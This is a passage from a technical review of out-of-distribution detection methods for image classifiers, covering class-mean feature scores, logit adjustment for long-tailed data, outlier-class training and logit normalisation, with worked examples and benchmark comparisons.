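PostMax divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector, using the same rule for every class. On ConvNeXtV2-H, it did as well as similarity to the class means, so that gain did not require a class-specific profile. On the other two networks, similarity to the class means did better. Adding the logit to the full similarity score raised the result by only 0.003 to 0.009.

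These comparisons suggest that most of the improvement comes from features rather than from correcting the logit scale. They are not conclusive, because Rabinowitz and colleagues never standardise the logit by class, and the versions without a logit also choose the predicted class differently. A direct test would use the same network to compare the maximum logit, SML, GHOST's feature deviation alone, ordinary GHOST, and GHOST with class-specific thresholds.

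### CADRef and the direction of a deviation

Ling, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *CADRef*, also compare features with class means but do not use class standard deviations. Their simpler method, CARef, averages the features of training images assigned to each class, including misclassified ones. Its error for a new input is the total absolute deviation from the predicted class's mean, divided by the total absolute size of the input's features:

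$$E(x) = \frac{\sum_i |h_i - m_{c,i}|}{\sum_i |h_i|}$$

In the earlier example, the error is $2/11 \approx 0.18$ for the ID input and $6/17 \approx 0.35$ for the OOD input, so a global threshold between these values would separate the two inputs. But CARef does not adjust for how much features normally vary within a class, so a global threshold may reject more ID inputs from classes whose features vary widely.

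CADRef divides the error into two parts. $E_+$ covers deviations that raise the predicted class's logit or leave it unchanged, and $E_-$ covers deviations that lower it. With $S(x)$ as a score computed from the logits, usually negative energy, and $\bar S$ as its average over the training images, CADRef rejects inputs for which this total is too large:

$$\frac{E_+(x)}{S(x)} + \frac{E_-(x)}{\bar S}$$

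Ling and colleagues found that $E_+$ separated ID from OOD images poorly when the logits were high. Dividing this part of the error by $S(x)$ reduces it more for inputs with high logit scores, which are more often ID. But the formula does not remove class differences in logit scale, because $\bar S$ is the same for all classes. A class whose logits are always high still gets a smaller total for the same feature errors.

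Averaged across seven ImageNet networks and six OOD datasets, the methods gave these results:

| Score | AUROC | Missed detection at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Maximum logit | 76.4% | 64.8% |
| CARef | 87.7% | 52.6% |
| CADRef | 88.2% | 50.3% |

Nearly all of the gain was already present in CARef, which uses the logits only to choose the predicted class. In its ablation on ResNet-50, dividing the distance from the class mean by feature size raised the AUROC from 74.3% to 89.9%, while feature size alone reached 79.7%. On ViT, the same division raised the AUROC only from 85.2% to 86.8%. Feature size alone reached just 20.1% there, meaning that OOD images usually had larger features than ID images.

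The logit part of CADRef can hurt detection when the logits contain little useful information. On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of OOD photographs, energy had an AUROC of 50.3%, about chance level, and CADRef scored 75.3%, below CARef's 78.0%. On NINCO, where energy reached 72.4%, adding the logit part raised the AUROC from CARef's 83.7% to 85.4%. Replacing energy with MSP lowered CADRef's average AUROC across the main tests to 86.0%, below CARef's average.

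The average AUROCs of CADRef and GHOST are not directly comparable, because the networks and OOD images differ. Ling and colleagues do not measure acceptance rates for individual classes, so CADRef's results are evidence that class means improve detection but not that they make it more even across classes.

### Global and class-specific projections

More class-specific information does not always improve a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this by simplifying the features before computing a score. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which training features varied most, then removed variation in the other directions. If the columns of $P$ are the retained directions and $m$ is the mean feature vector, the projected features are

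$$\hat h = P P^\top (h - m) + m$$

A global projection uses the same $P$ and $m$ for all classes, while a class-predicted projection uses the directions and mean of the class the network predicts.

On convolutional networks, global projection improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons and three other feature-based scores in 70–80% of comparisons. Class-specific projections did not help these three scores, and projecting onto the predicted class's directions made one of them significantly worse. The main exception was PCA reconstruction error, which measures how much of a feature vector the projection removes. Using the predicted class's directions improved this score in all 32 comparisons.

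One possible explanation is that an OOD input's unusual features often lie outside the main directions of its predicted class. Projecting the input onto those directions removes this evidence before most scores can use it, whereas reconstruction error measures what was removed. In the earlier example, a projection that set the third feature to A's mean of 2 would make the OOD input look typical of A.

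The results differed for fine-tuned transformers. Class-predicted projection gave the largest gain, improving the gradient-based score GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons. Global projection gave smaller but fairly consistent gains for MSP, the maximum logit and energy, which improved in 66% to 88% of comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that features in the convolutional networks were close to neural collapse, so the classes could share a small set of directions. The transformers were further from collapse and may have kept more class-specific variation from their earlier training, but the researchers describe this explanation as exploratory.

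## Uneven class frequencies in training data

Class profiles and class-specific thresholds need a fair number of examples from every class, but real collections of photographs or medical scans often have very few for some classes. In long-tailed data, a small number of classes, called head classes, have many examples, while the many remaining tail classes have few. A network trained on such data tends to give head and tail classes different logit scales, partly because it has learned how common each class is.

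Researchers usually study uneven class frequencies by removing images from balanced datasets. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) lists the class sizes of the standard versions. CIFAR10-LT has 5,000 training images of its most common class and 50 of its rarest, an imbalance ratio of 100. CIFAR100-LT has the same ratio, with class sizes from 500 down to 5. In ImageNet-LT, class sizes range from 1,280 down to 5, a ratio of 256. The in-distribution test images remain balanced, so class frequencies differ between training and testing.

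### How class frequency enters the logits

Suppose class H has 100 times as many training examples as class T, and the features carry no information about the class yet. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the class frequencies, which requires H's bias to exceed T's by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Some offset remains useful even after the network learns better features, because H is still a better guess than T for an unclear training image.

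The weights can produce the same offset. In many networks the last features pass through ReLU units and are never negative, so lengthening a class's weight vector in the direction of the average features raises its logit on nearly every input. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that the most common class had the longest weight vector. Unlike a bias, a longer weight vector can also increase the spread of the winning logits.

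The model also learns poorer features for tail classes, because a few dozen images cover little of a class's variety. New images of a tail class can therefore have lower winning logits than its training images, as Kim and Kim's measurements suggest.

### Removing the prior with Bayes' rule

Let $\pi_y$ be the frequency of class $y$ in the training data, also called its prior. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{P(x)}$$

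If the softmax outputs equal these probabilities, the logits must be

$$z_y = \log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for every class. Subtracting $\log \pi_y$ removes the prior, and the softmax of the new logits gives the class probabilities that would hold if all classes were equally common. Shin and Chung (2024), in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, use this derivation to explain logit adjustment, a method that Menon and colleagues introduced for long-tailed classification.

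With frequencies of 100/101 for H and 1/101 for T, the subtraction adds 0.01 to H's logit and 4.62 to T's:

| Evidence in the input | Logits (H, T) | Prediction and MSP | Adjusted logits (H, T) | Prediction and MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None either way | 4.61, 0 | H, 0.990 | 4.62, 4.62 | Tie, 0.500 |
| Some for T | 5, 2 | H, 0.953 | 5.01, 6.62 | T, 0.833 |
| Strong for T | 3, 4 | T, 0.731 | 3.01, 8.62 | T, 0.996 |
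| Strong for H | 9, 1 | H, 0.9997 | 9.01, 5.62 | H, 0.968 |

The first row could describe an OOD input that resembles neither class. The prior alone gives this input 99% confidence in H, compared with 73% for a clear example of T. The maximum logit also wrongly ranks the OOD input (4.61) above the example of T (4). Adjustment corrects both the confidence and the maximum logit.

Logit adjustment can also take place during training. The loss adds $\log \pi_y$ to each logit before computing the softmax, so the network no longer has to include the prior in its logits. Subtracting the log frequencies at test time would then correct for the prior twice.

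The subtraction is exact only if the network's probabilities are accurate. If an overconfident network produces logits twice as large as they should be, the offset between H and T is 9.2, and subtracting 4.6 removes only half of it. The adjusted probabilities also apply only if all classes are equally common in use. If T stays rare, the original probabilities are the right ones for choosing a label.

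### Why spread remains

Subtracting a constant from a class's scores changes their mean but not their standard deviation. In the earlier example, the maximum logits of classes A and B have means of 12 and 7 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. If A is 100 times as common as B in training, and the same inputs still fall in each class after adjustment, the means become 12.01 and 11.62 while the standard deviations stay at 2 and 1.

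With equally many test inputs in each class, a global threshold of 9.32 on the adjusted scores rejects 5% of all ID inputs, with rates of 8.9% for A and 1.1% for B. Before adjustment, the global threshold rejected 0.08% of A and 9.9% of B, so the adjustment reverses the inequality instead of removing it. It still improves detection in this example. When OOD inputs are split evenly between the classes, the adjusted score misses 25% of them, compared with 46% for the raw maximum logit and 22% for class-specific thresholds.

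Dividing by class standard deviations would correct the remaining difference, but standard deviations are hard to estimate for classes with few training images. The main practical advantage of log frequencies is that they require only the number of training images in each class.

### Rejected tail inputs and accepted OOD inputs

Shin and Chung measured the first kind of error on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10-LT, with SVHN as OOD data. The next table gives average confidence and the false rejection rate at 95% detection. The rarest third refers to the number of training images:

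| Training method | Confidence: all ID / rarest third / OOD | False rejection: all classes / rarest third |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% / 90.2% / 87.0% | 61.5% / 80.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 92.8% / 89.5% / 81.7% | 52.6% / 66.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 65.0% / 46.6% / 10.9% | 15.7% / 25.6% |
| Logit adjustment and outlier exposure | 64.0% / 46.6% / 10.9% | 17.9% / 28.5% |

With ordinary training, average confidence was only three percentage points higher for rare classes than for OOD images. Logit adjustment during training lowered false rejection in the rarest third of classes by 14 points. Outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to training and penalises the network unless it spreads its probability for them evenly over the classes, lowered it by 55 points.

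*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar difference when OOD images are compared with head and tail images separately. For a CIFAR10-LT network trained with outlier exposure, AUROC against OOD images was 96.0% for head classes and 82.6% for tail classes. On CIFAR100-LT, it was 84.4% and 64.1%. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR10-LT tail images would also accept 72% of the OOD images, compared with 21% for a threshold that accepted 95% of the head images.

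Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) present evidence in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* that networks mistake OOD inputs for head classes. They set the cut-off to catch 95% of OOD images and sorted the missed ones by predicted class. With each of three training methods on CIFAR10-LT, the networks assigned most of the missed images to head classes, though the paper shows this only in charts. The detected images were spread much more evenly across classes. Head classes therefore seem to receive the most confident OOD predictions, not just a larger share of all OOD predictions.

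Logit adjustment and outlier exposure can conflict. Logit adjustment encourages confident predictions of tail classes, but outlier exposure trains the model to assign equal probabilities to all classes on unfamiliar images, and tail images can look unfamiliar. In a batch of 256 ordinary CIFAR10-LT images, only about one belongs to the rarest class, so a similarly sized batch of outliers can dominate the updates to that class's weight vector. Adding outlier exposure to logit adjustment lowered accuracy on the rarest third of classes from 64.2% to 57.9%.

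Shin and Chung avoid the conflict by using the length of the feature vector to detect OOD inputs. Their training lengthens the features of ID images and uses outliers only to set the statistics in the network's normalisation layers. For the rarest third of classes, false rejection fell to 15.3% and accuracy rose to 66.9%. Because the method changes both the training and the score, the result provides little evidence about the effect of correcting logits.

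### ImOOD

Liu, Fu and colleagues extend the frequency correction from the choice of class to the probability that an input is ID at all. Their method, ImOOD, writes this probability for balanced data as

$$P^{\text{bal}}(\text{ID} \mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(\text{ID} \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{ID})}{\pi_y}$$

The factor $\gamma_y(x)$ accounts for differences between the balanced and unbalanced distributions within a class. In the simplest case, it equals $1/K$. For H and T, $\beta$ is then 0.505 when the classifier is certain of H and 50.5 when it is certain of T. The correction addresses both errors by making tail predictions look more familiar and head predictions less familiar.

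Taken literally, the product can exceed 1. An input assigned to T with an ID probability of 0.5 would get a balanced probability of 25. The cause is an assumption in the proof that class frequencies do not affect how common each input is overall. If the inputs within each class keep their distribution and the overall share of OOD inputs stays the same, Bayes' rule instead multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P^{\text{bal}}(\text{ID} \mid x)}{P^{\text{bal}}(\text{OOD} \mid x)} = \beta(x)\,\frac{P(\text{ID} \mid x)}{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)} \quad \text{with } \gamma_y(x) = \frac{1}{K}$$

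Starting from a probability of 0.5, this gives 0.98 for the input assigned to T and 0.34 for one assigned to H.

ImOOD mainly applies the correction in training. The network gets an extra output $g(x)$, which a sigmoid function turns into an ID probability, and learns it from ID images and auxiliary outliers. Before comparing this output with the correct answer, the loss shifts it to $g(x) - \Delta(x)$, where

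$$\Delta(x) = \log\left[(\beta(x) - 1)\,e^{g(x)} + \beta(x)\right]$$

For a tail image with $\beta = 50.5$ and $g = 0$, the shift is 4.6, so the loss treats the output as −4.6 and pushes the network to raise it. For an outlier that resembles H, with $\beta = 0.505$ and $g = -2$, the shift is −0.83, so the loss treats the output as −1.17, which is closer to an ID prediction, and pushes the network to lower it further. After training, the detector uses $g(x)$ without $\beta$ or $\gamma$.

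Using probabilities also makes this formula fail for some values. With $\beta = 0.505$, the number inside the logarithm becomes negative once $g$ exceeds about 0.02, so the shift is undefined. Using odds instead would give the simpler shift $\Delta = \log \beta$, which is always defined. Liu, Fu and colleagues restrict the shift to be non-negative for ID images and non-positive for outliers, and they learn $\gamma$ with a penalty that discourages probabilities above 1.

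Their tests on CIFAR10-LT separate the prior from the learned factor:

| Use of the correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 90.06% |
| At test time, constant $\gamma$ | 90.34% |
| At test time, $\gamma$ by class, fitted to another network's values | 90.86% |
| In training, constant $\gamma$ | 89.75% |
| In training, $\gamma$ learned for each class | 92.04% |
| In training, $\gamma$ learned for each class and input | 92.23% |

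All of these detectors learned from auxiliary outliers. Using class frequencies alone raised AUROC by 0.28 percentage points when applied at test time and lowered it by 0.31 when applied in training, so most of ImOOD's gain came from learning $\gamma$. The frequencies alone may have helped little because the classifier already used the logit-adjusted training loss. Its ordinary softmax would then be close to balanced, and dividing by $\pi_y$ would correct for frequency twice. The learned $\gamma$ was higher for head classes, which partly cancels that division.

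PASCL is an earlier method that trains the features of tail images to differ from those of outliers. Adding ImOOD to it raised AUROC from 91.0% to 92.9% on CIFAR10-LT, from 73.3% to 74.2% on CIFAR100-LT and from 68.0% to 74.7% on ImageNet-LT. In the charts of errors by class, ImOOD rejected fewer tail images and accepted fewer OOD images as head classes, but the errors were still uneven across classes.

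### Prior-weighted scores

A detector can instead use class frequencies to reweight the scores of an already trained network. Jiang and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023, which later papers call ClassPrior. Shin and Chung point out that the method relies on the bias that uneven training data produce, so it is hard to combine with training methods that remove that bias.

In a later comparison, Miao and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.1% for ClassPrior on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 74.3% for MSP and 89.8% for outlier exposure. But they describe ClassPrior as fitting the network's predictions on outliers to a long-tailed distribution, which involves training on outlier data. The gain over MSP therefore probably includes the effect of the outliers, so it does not isolate the effect of this correction.

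Liu, Fu and colleagues compared ClassPrior and ImOOD using a MobileNet and another long-tailed version of ImageNet, without training on real outliers. ClassPrior had AUROCs of 82.5% on iNaturalist and 69.6% on textures. ImOOD, trained with artificial outliers, reached 86.2% and 72.8%. This suggests that retraining can do better than reweighting, but the comparison has no uncorrected baseline, so it is unclear how much reweighting itself contributed.

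### COCL and the outlier class

Miao and colleagues give the outliers a class of their own instead of asking for equal probabilities. Their method, calibrated outlier class learning (COCL), uses the softmax probability of this extra class as the OOD score. At test time it subtracts the log frequency of every class, including the outlier class $K+1$:

$$P(y = i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i - \tau \log \pi_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} e^{z_j - \tau \log \pi_j}}$$

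The constant $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction and is normally 1. The training data cannot provide a frequency for OOD inputs, so the researchers set $\pi_{K+1} = 1$, the sum of the known classes' frequencies. The outlier logit then stays the same while the tail logits rise.

Suppose a tail image has logits of −4 for H, 2 for T and 3 for the outlier class, and an OOD image has logits of 2, −4 and 3 in the same order. Both start with an outlier probability of 0.73. The correction lowers it to 0.03 for the tail image and 0.68 for the OOD image. An OOD image with the same logits as the tail image would also drop to 0.03, so the correction can make the detector miss more OOD inputs that are assigned to tail classes.

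COCL changes training too. One loss pulls tail images towards a learned prototype for their class and away from outliers. Another groups the outliers together and pushes them away from head images. Miao and colleagues tested these changes with and without the test-time correction, giving the clearest available separation of the effects. The figures are AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
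|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no auxiliary outliers | 74.3% | 63.9% | 55.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 89.8% | 73.5% | 68.3% |
| Outlier class | 89.9% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
| Outlier class, test-time correction | 92.1% | 75.5% | 70.4% |
| Outlier class, new training losses | 91.7% | 76.1% | 70.8% |
| Full COCL | 93.3% | 78.3% | 71.9% |

Training on outliers accounts for most of the improvement over MSP, between 10 and 15 percentage points. The test-time correction adds about 2 points to the plain outlier class and between 1.1 and 2.2 points after the new training losses. It improves classification much more, raising tail accuracy from 56.5% to 76.6% on CIFAR10-LT and from 8.0% to 26.0% on ImageNet-LT without retraining.

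Full COCL also narrowed the gap between head and tail detection. On CIFAR10-LT, its AUROC against OOD images was 96.3% for head classes and 91.9% for tail classes. With the plain outlier class, the scores were 95.8% and 84.8%. On CIFAR100-LT, full COCL still had a large gap, with 87.7% for head classes and 74.9% for tail classes.

The outlier class may also combine better with logit adjustment than outlier exposure does. In a separate comparison on CIFAR10-LT, adding logit adjustment lowered the AUROC of outlier exposure from 89.8% to 89.5% but raised that of the outlier class from 89.9% to 91.6%. Training with an outlier class does not require the known classes to have equal probabilities on unfamiliar images, so the conflict that Shin and Chung describe is weaker.

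COCL helps more when classes are more uneven. On CIFAR10-LT, its AUROC gain over the plain outlier class was 0.5 points at an imbalance ratio of 10, 1.4 at 50 and 3.4 at 100. However, a higher ratio also means less training data. If class sizes start at 5,000 and shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next, about 20,400 training images remain at a ratio of 10 and about 12,400 at a ratio of 100. Some of the increase in COCL's gain may come from this smaller training set.

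### RSCL's class-wise temperatures

Refined Separate Class Learning (RSCL), a method by Feng and colleagues, gives each class its own temperature. RSCL uses these temperatures in a contrastive training loss, not in the softmax at test time. The loss pulls some pairs of feature vectors together and pushes others apart. A pair with similarity $s$ enters the loss through $e^{s/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, so a lower temperature makes the loss more sensitive to similar pairs.

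The temperature for class $c$ in training epoch $e$ of $E$ is

$$\hat\tau_c = \tau\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{e}{E}}\,\sqrt{\hat n_c}\right)$$

where $\hat n_c$ is the class size divided by the length of the vector of all class sizes. With $\tau = 0.1$, every class starts near 0.1. By the end of training on CIFAR10-LT, the most common class is at about 0.011 and the rarest at about 0.091. For a head image and an outlier with a similarity of 0.2, $e^{s/\tau}$ rises from 7.4 to about 180 million, so the loss pushes strongly against any remaining resemblance between them. In tail classes, the smaller reduction draws images of the same class closer together. Feng and colleagues warn that too low a temperature there could blur the differences between tail classes.

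RSCL also selects which outliers to train on. It draws three times as many as it needs and groups them by whether the network's predictions lean towards head classes, tail classes or neither. It trains on a mixture of the three groups at first and only on the neutral group in the last quarter of training. On CIFAR100-LT, training with the losses but neither refinement gave an AUROC of 74.2%. Class-wise temperatures alone raised it to 75.2%, outlier selection alone to 75.3%, and both together to 76.1%.

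The temperatures therefore add about one point. Part of that gain may come from lowering the temperature during training, because they were compared with a fixed temperature. Giving every class the same falling temperature would separate this effect from the effect of varying the temperature by class.

At test time, RSCL flags an input as out-of-distribution when the ordinary softmax probability of its outlier class exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to detect 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, RSCL wrongly rejected 27.7% of in-distribution inputs on CIFAR10-LT and 62.9% on CIFAR100-LT, compared with 33.0% and 67.7% for PASCL. Accuracy on tail classes also rose, from 65.4% to 70.4% on CIFAR10-LT and from 19.4% to 22.9% on CIFAR100-LT.

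### Recent results and the role of pre-training

The largest recent gains on the CIFAR benchmarks come from better features. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a network trained on another large dataset and adapt its normalisation layers to the long-tailed data. They then connect images with similar features in a graph and use a second network to combine information from neighbouring images, which adds to the information available for tail images.

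All the methods in the next table use auxiliary outliers, but only the last two use a pre-trained network:

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCL | 93.3% | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| COCL with ImOOD | 93.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| RSCL | 93.5% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Pre-trained network with MSP | 94.1% | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| Pre-trained network with graph | 97.4% | 85.1% | 74.8% |

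On both CIFAR benchmarks, MSP on a fine-tuned pre-trained network had a higher AUROC than the three methods designed for long-tailed data. The graph added another 3 to 6 points and raised tail accuracy to 88.8% on CIFAR10-LT and 51.2% on CIFAR100-LT. The graph was much less useful without pre-training. When Udayangani and colleagues added it to a network trained from scratch with outlier exposure, AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell from 89.8% to 84.3%.

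At test time the graph contains both ID and OOD images, so an image's score can depend on the other images in the graph. The gain could change if OOD inputs were much rarer in deployment than in the test.

Small differences between results from different papers mean little, especially on ImageNet-LT. COCL's AUROC on that dataset was 71.9% in its own paper, 73.9% when Liu, Fu and colleagues reran it, and 69.9% in the comparison by Udayangani and colleagues. Feng and colleagues obtained 72.1% without COCL's test-time correction. They say RSCL still performs best when compared with the original COCL, but the original's published AUROC on CIFAR100-LT is 78.3%, above RSCL's 76.1%.

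The values labelled FPR95 are even less comparable. Liu, Fu and colleagues, like Udayangani and colleagues, list 33.4% for PASCL and 30.9% for COCL on CIFAR10-LT in the same column. The PASCL figure appears to be the false rejection rate at 95% detection, whereas the COCL figure is the missed detection rate at 95% acceptance. When Miao and colleagues measured missed detection for both methods, PASCL's rate was 42.9%, so COCL's lead was 12 percentage points instead of 2.5.

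## Normalising each input's logits

Corrections based on class frequencies or class averages treat each class separately. Other methods rescale all of an input's logits by a single number, which differs from input to input. These methods are meant to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, which does not necessarily bring the logit scales of different classes closer together.

### Why cross-entropy favours long logit vectors

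Multiplying a logit vector by a number $s > 1$ makes it longer without changing its direction. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class $c$ doesn't change. Every margin $m_k$ becomes $s\,m_k$, so each term $e^{-m_k}$ in the margin formula for MSP becomes $e^{-s\,m_k}$. Unless all the logits are equal, at least one of these terms shrinks and none grows, so confidence rises.

For a correctly classified input, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log \text{MSP}$, so training can keep lowering it by lengthening the logit vector. For example, if the logits are 6, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.055 to 0.003 and raises the confidence from 0.947 to 0.997. If the second class is correct, doubling them raises the loss from 3.05 to 6.00. Once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, lengthening the logit vectors usually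 lowers the overall training loss.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trace overconfidence to the growth of logit vectors during training. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the vectors grew to an average length of 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for unfamiliar SVHN images, so the SVHN images also received confident predictions.

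### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues' training loss, LogitNorm, divides each logit vector by its length before applying the softmax. For an image of class $y$ it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(\tau\|z\|)}}$$

Dividing each input's logit vector $z$ by $\tau\|z\|$ gives it length $1/\tau$, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction. Unlike a shared temperature, the effective temperature $\tau\|z\|$ is higher for inputs with longer logit vectors.

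The constant $\tau$ has to be small. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the best possible vector has a winning logit of 0.949 and nine losing logits of −0.105, which gives a confidence of 0.24 and a loss of 1.42. Wei and colleagues prove a looser lower limit of 0.80 on the loss. They use $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which gives vectors of length 25 and allows a loss very close to zero. They chose $\tau$ by training several networks and testing detection on random noise.

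LogitNorm divides each logit vector by its length only during training. At test time the detector uses the raw logits, whose lengths can still vary. These lengths averaged 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN images, a ratio of 3.0, compared with 1.2 after ordinary training. LogitNorm therefore keeps vector length in the score and makes it a better sign of familiarity. Penalising long vectors did not have this effect, because it made the vectors short for both kinds of image (1.90 and 1.74). It also lowered the average AUROC from 91.6% to 73.3%.

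These results are for WideResNets, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Training data and score | Missed detection at 95% acceptance, cross-entropy | Missed detection, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 49.5% | 15.7% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 26.8% | 19.1% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 79.8% | 58.5% | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 70.9% | 65.5% | 81.5% | 84.8% |

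On CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to energy without retraining achieved about two thirds of the reduction in missed detections. The CIFAR-100 gains depended heavily on the OOD images. With MSP, missed detections fell from 67.9% to 13.9% on one set of cropped scenes but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places365.

LogitNorm barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it made the network's raw confidence far too low. The network labelled 94.7% of images correctly, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 points for ordinary training with the same correction.

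### What dividing by length leaves in place

Dividing an input's logit vector by its length removes any factor that multiplies all of the logits. For example, (6, 3, 1) and (12, 6, 2) both become (0.885, 0.442, 0.147). The division does not remove a constant that the network adds to one class's logit.

Suppose that typical inputs of classes A and B would have the logits (7, 0, 1) and (0, 7, 1), but that A's output unit adds 5 to its logit for every input. The typical winning logits are then 12 and 7, as in the earlier examples. The table also includes inputs whose winning logits are one standard deviation lower, at 10 and 6:

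| Input | Logits (A, B, C) | Length | Winning logit divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of A | 12, 0, 1 | 12.04 | 0.997 |
| One standard deviation lower in A | 10, 0, 1 | 10.05 | 0.995 |
| Typical of B | 5, 7, 1 | 8.66 | 0.808 |
| One standard deviation lower in B | 5, 6, 1 | 7.87 | 0.762 |

After division, A still scores higher than B, but B's scores now vary more. A drop of one standard deviation lowers the score by 0.046 in B and only 0.0015 in A. A global threshold of 0.78 would accept both A inputs and reject the second B input, although that input is no more unusual for its class than the second A input.

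Division aligns the classes if A's vectors differ only in being longer. For example, (12, 0, 0) and (0, 7, 0) both get a score of 1. But LogitNorm detectors use raw logits, so they do not benefit from this. Even if training made the divided vectors of all classes equally good, the raw vectors could have an average length of 2 in one class and 1 in another. The loss would be the same, but the mean maximum logit would be twice as high in the first class. LogitNorm therefore does not directly limit differences in logit scale between classes. SML, by contrast, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation for each predicted class.

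### Scaling by distance to the decision boundaries

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm concentrated a ResNet-18's features in a few directions. They attribute this to a close relation between the lengths of the logit and feature vectors, which makes LogitNorm similar to dividing by the distance of the features from the origin. Their extended version, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and its rivals:

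$$D(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne c} \frac{m_k}{\|w_c - w_k\|}$$

The margin between classes $c$ and $k$ is the difference between their logits, which is zero on the boundary between the classes. Dividing the margin by $\|w_c - w_k\|$ gives the input's distance from that boundary in feature space. If the logits are 6, 3 and 1, and the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the distances from the first class's boundaries with the other two are 2.12 and 3.54. The logits are then divided by the average distance, 2.83, so the loss is computed from 2.12, 1.06 and 0.35.

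ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune. Doubling all the weight vectors and biases doubles the logits but leaves $D$ unchanged, so the length of the weight vectors plays the role of $\tau$. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither $D$ nor ELogitNorm's softmax, but it does change LogitNorm's softmax because it changes the length of the logit vector.

The distance formula accounts for the spacing between weight vectors, but margins can still differ between classes. If an input is equally far from all its boundaries, its margins after scaling equal the lengths $\|w_c - w_k\|$. A class whose weight vector is twice as far from the others therefore keeps margins twice as large. As with LogitNorm, the scaling is part of the training loss, and ordinary detectors then run on the trained network.

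The theoretical argument for ELogitNorm exaggerates its difference from LogitNorm. According to the argument, LogitNorm's scaling factor reaches its minimum at a single point, whereas ELogitNorm's does so on a 503-dimensional set when the network has 512 features and ten classes. The argument gets a single point only because it replaces logit length with feature length. Ignoring limits on feature values, all ten logits can be zero on a set with at least 502 dimensions, because this imposes only ten conditions on the 512 features.

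The experiments used OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD images. The table gives AUROCs for MSP. The networks were ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k:

| Training data | Cross-entropy, near / far | LogitNorm, near / far | ELogitNorm, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 92.3% / 96.7% | 92.4% / 96.6% |
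| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 78.5% / 81.5% | 79.7% / 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 82.7% / 93.0% | 83.1% / 93.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0% / 85.2% | 74.6% / 91.5% | 76.9% / 93.2% |

The ELogitNorm values for CIFAR-10 are averages recalculated from the paper's results for individual datasets, because its printed averages of 92.9% and 96.7% do not match those results. With the recalculated values, ELogitNorm and LogitNorm are almost tied on CIFAR-10.

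With MSP, ELogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four training datasets but lowered near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The losses were often larger with other detectors. Near-OOD AUROC fell for all six detectors tested on CIFAR-100, by up to 2.7 percentage points, and for four of the six on ImageNet-200, by up to 4.0 points. These results contradict the claim in the supplement that ELogitNorm consistently improves both near- and far-OOD detection.

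ELogitNorm preserved classification accuracy better than LogitNorm. After 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm. In a reply to reviewers, Ding, Liu and colleagues called class imbalance "orthogonal to OOD detection" and did not test it. But the experiments on long-tailed data suggest that the two are closely connected.

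### Classifiers with fixed weight or feature lengths

A classifier can also remove lengths from the formula for the logit itself. Leaving out the biases, the choices are:

| Length fixed in the classifier | Logit | Class differences that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors | $s\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$ | Feature lengths and angles |
| Feature vectors | $s\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k$ | Weight lengths and angles |
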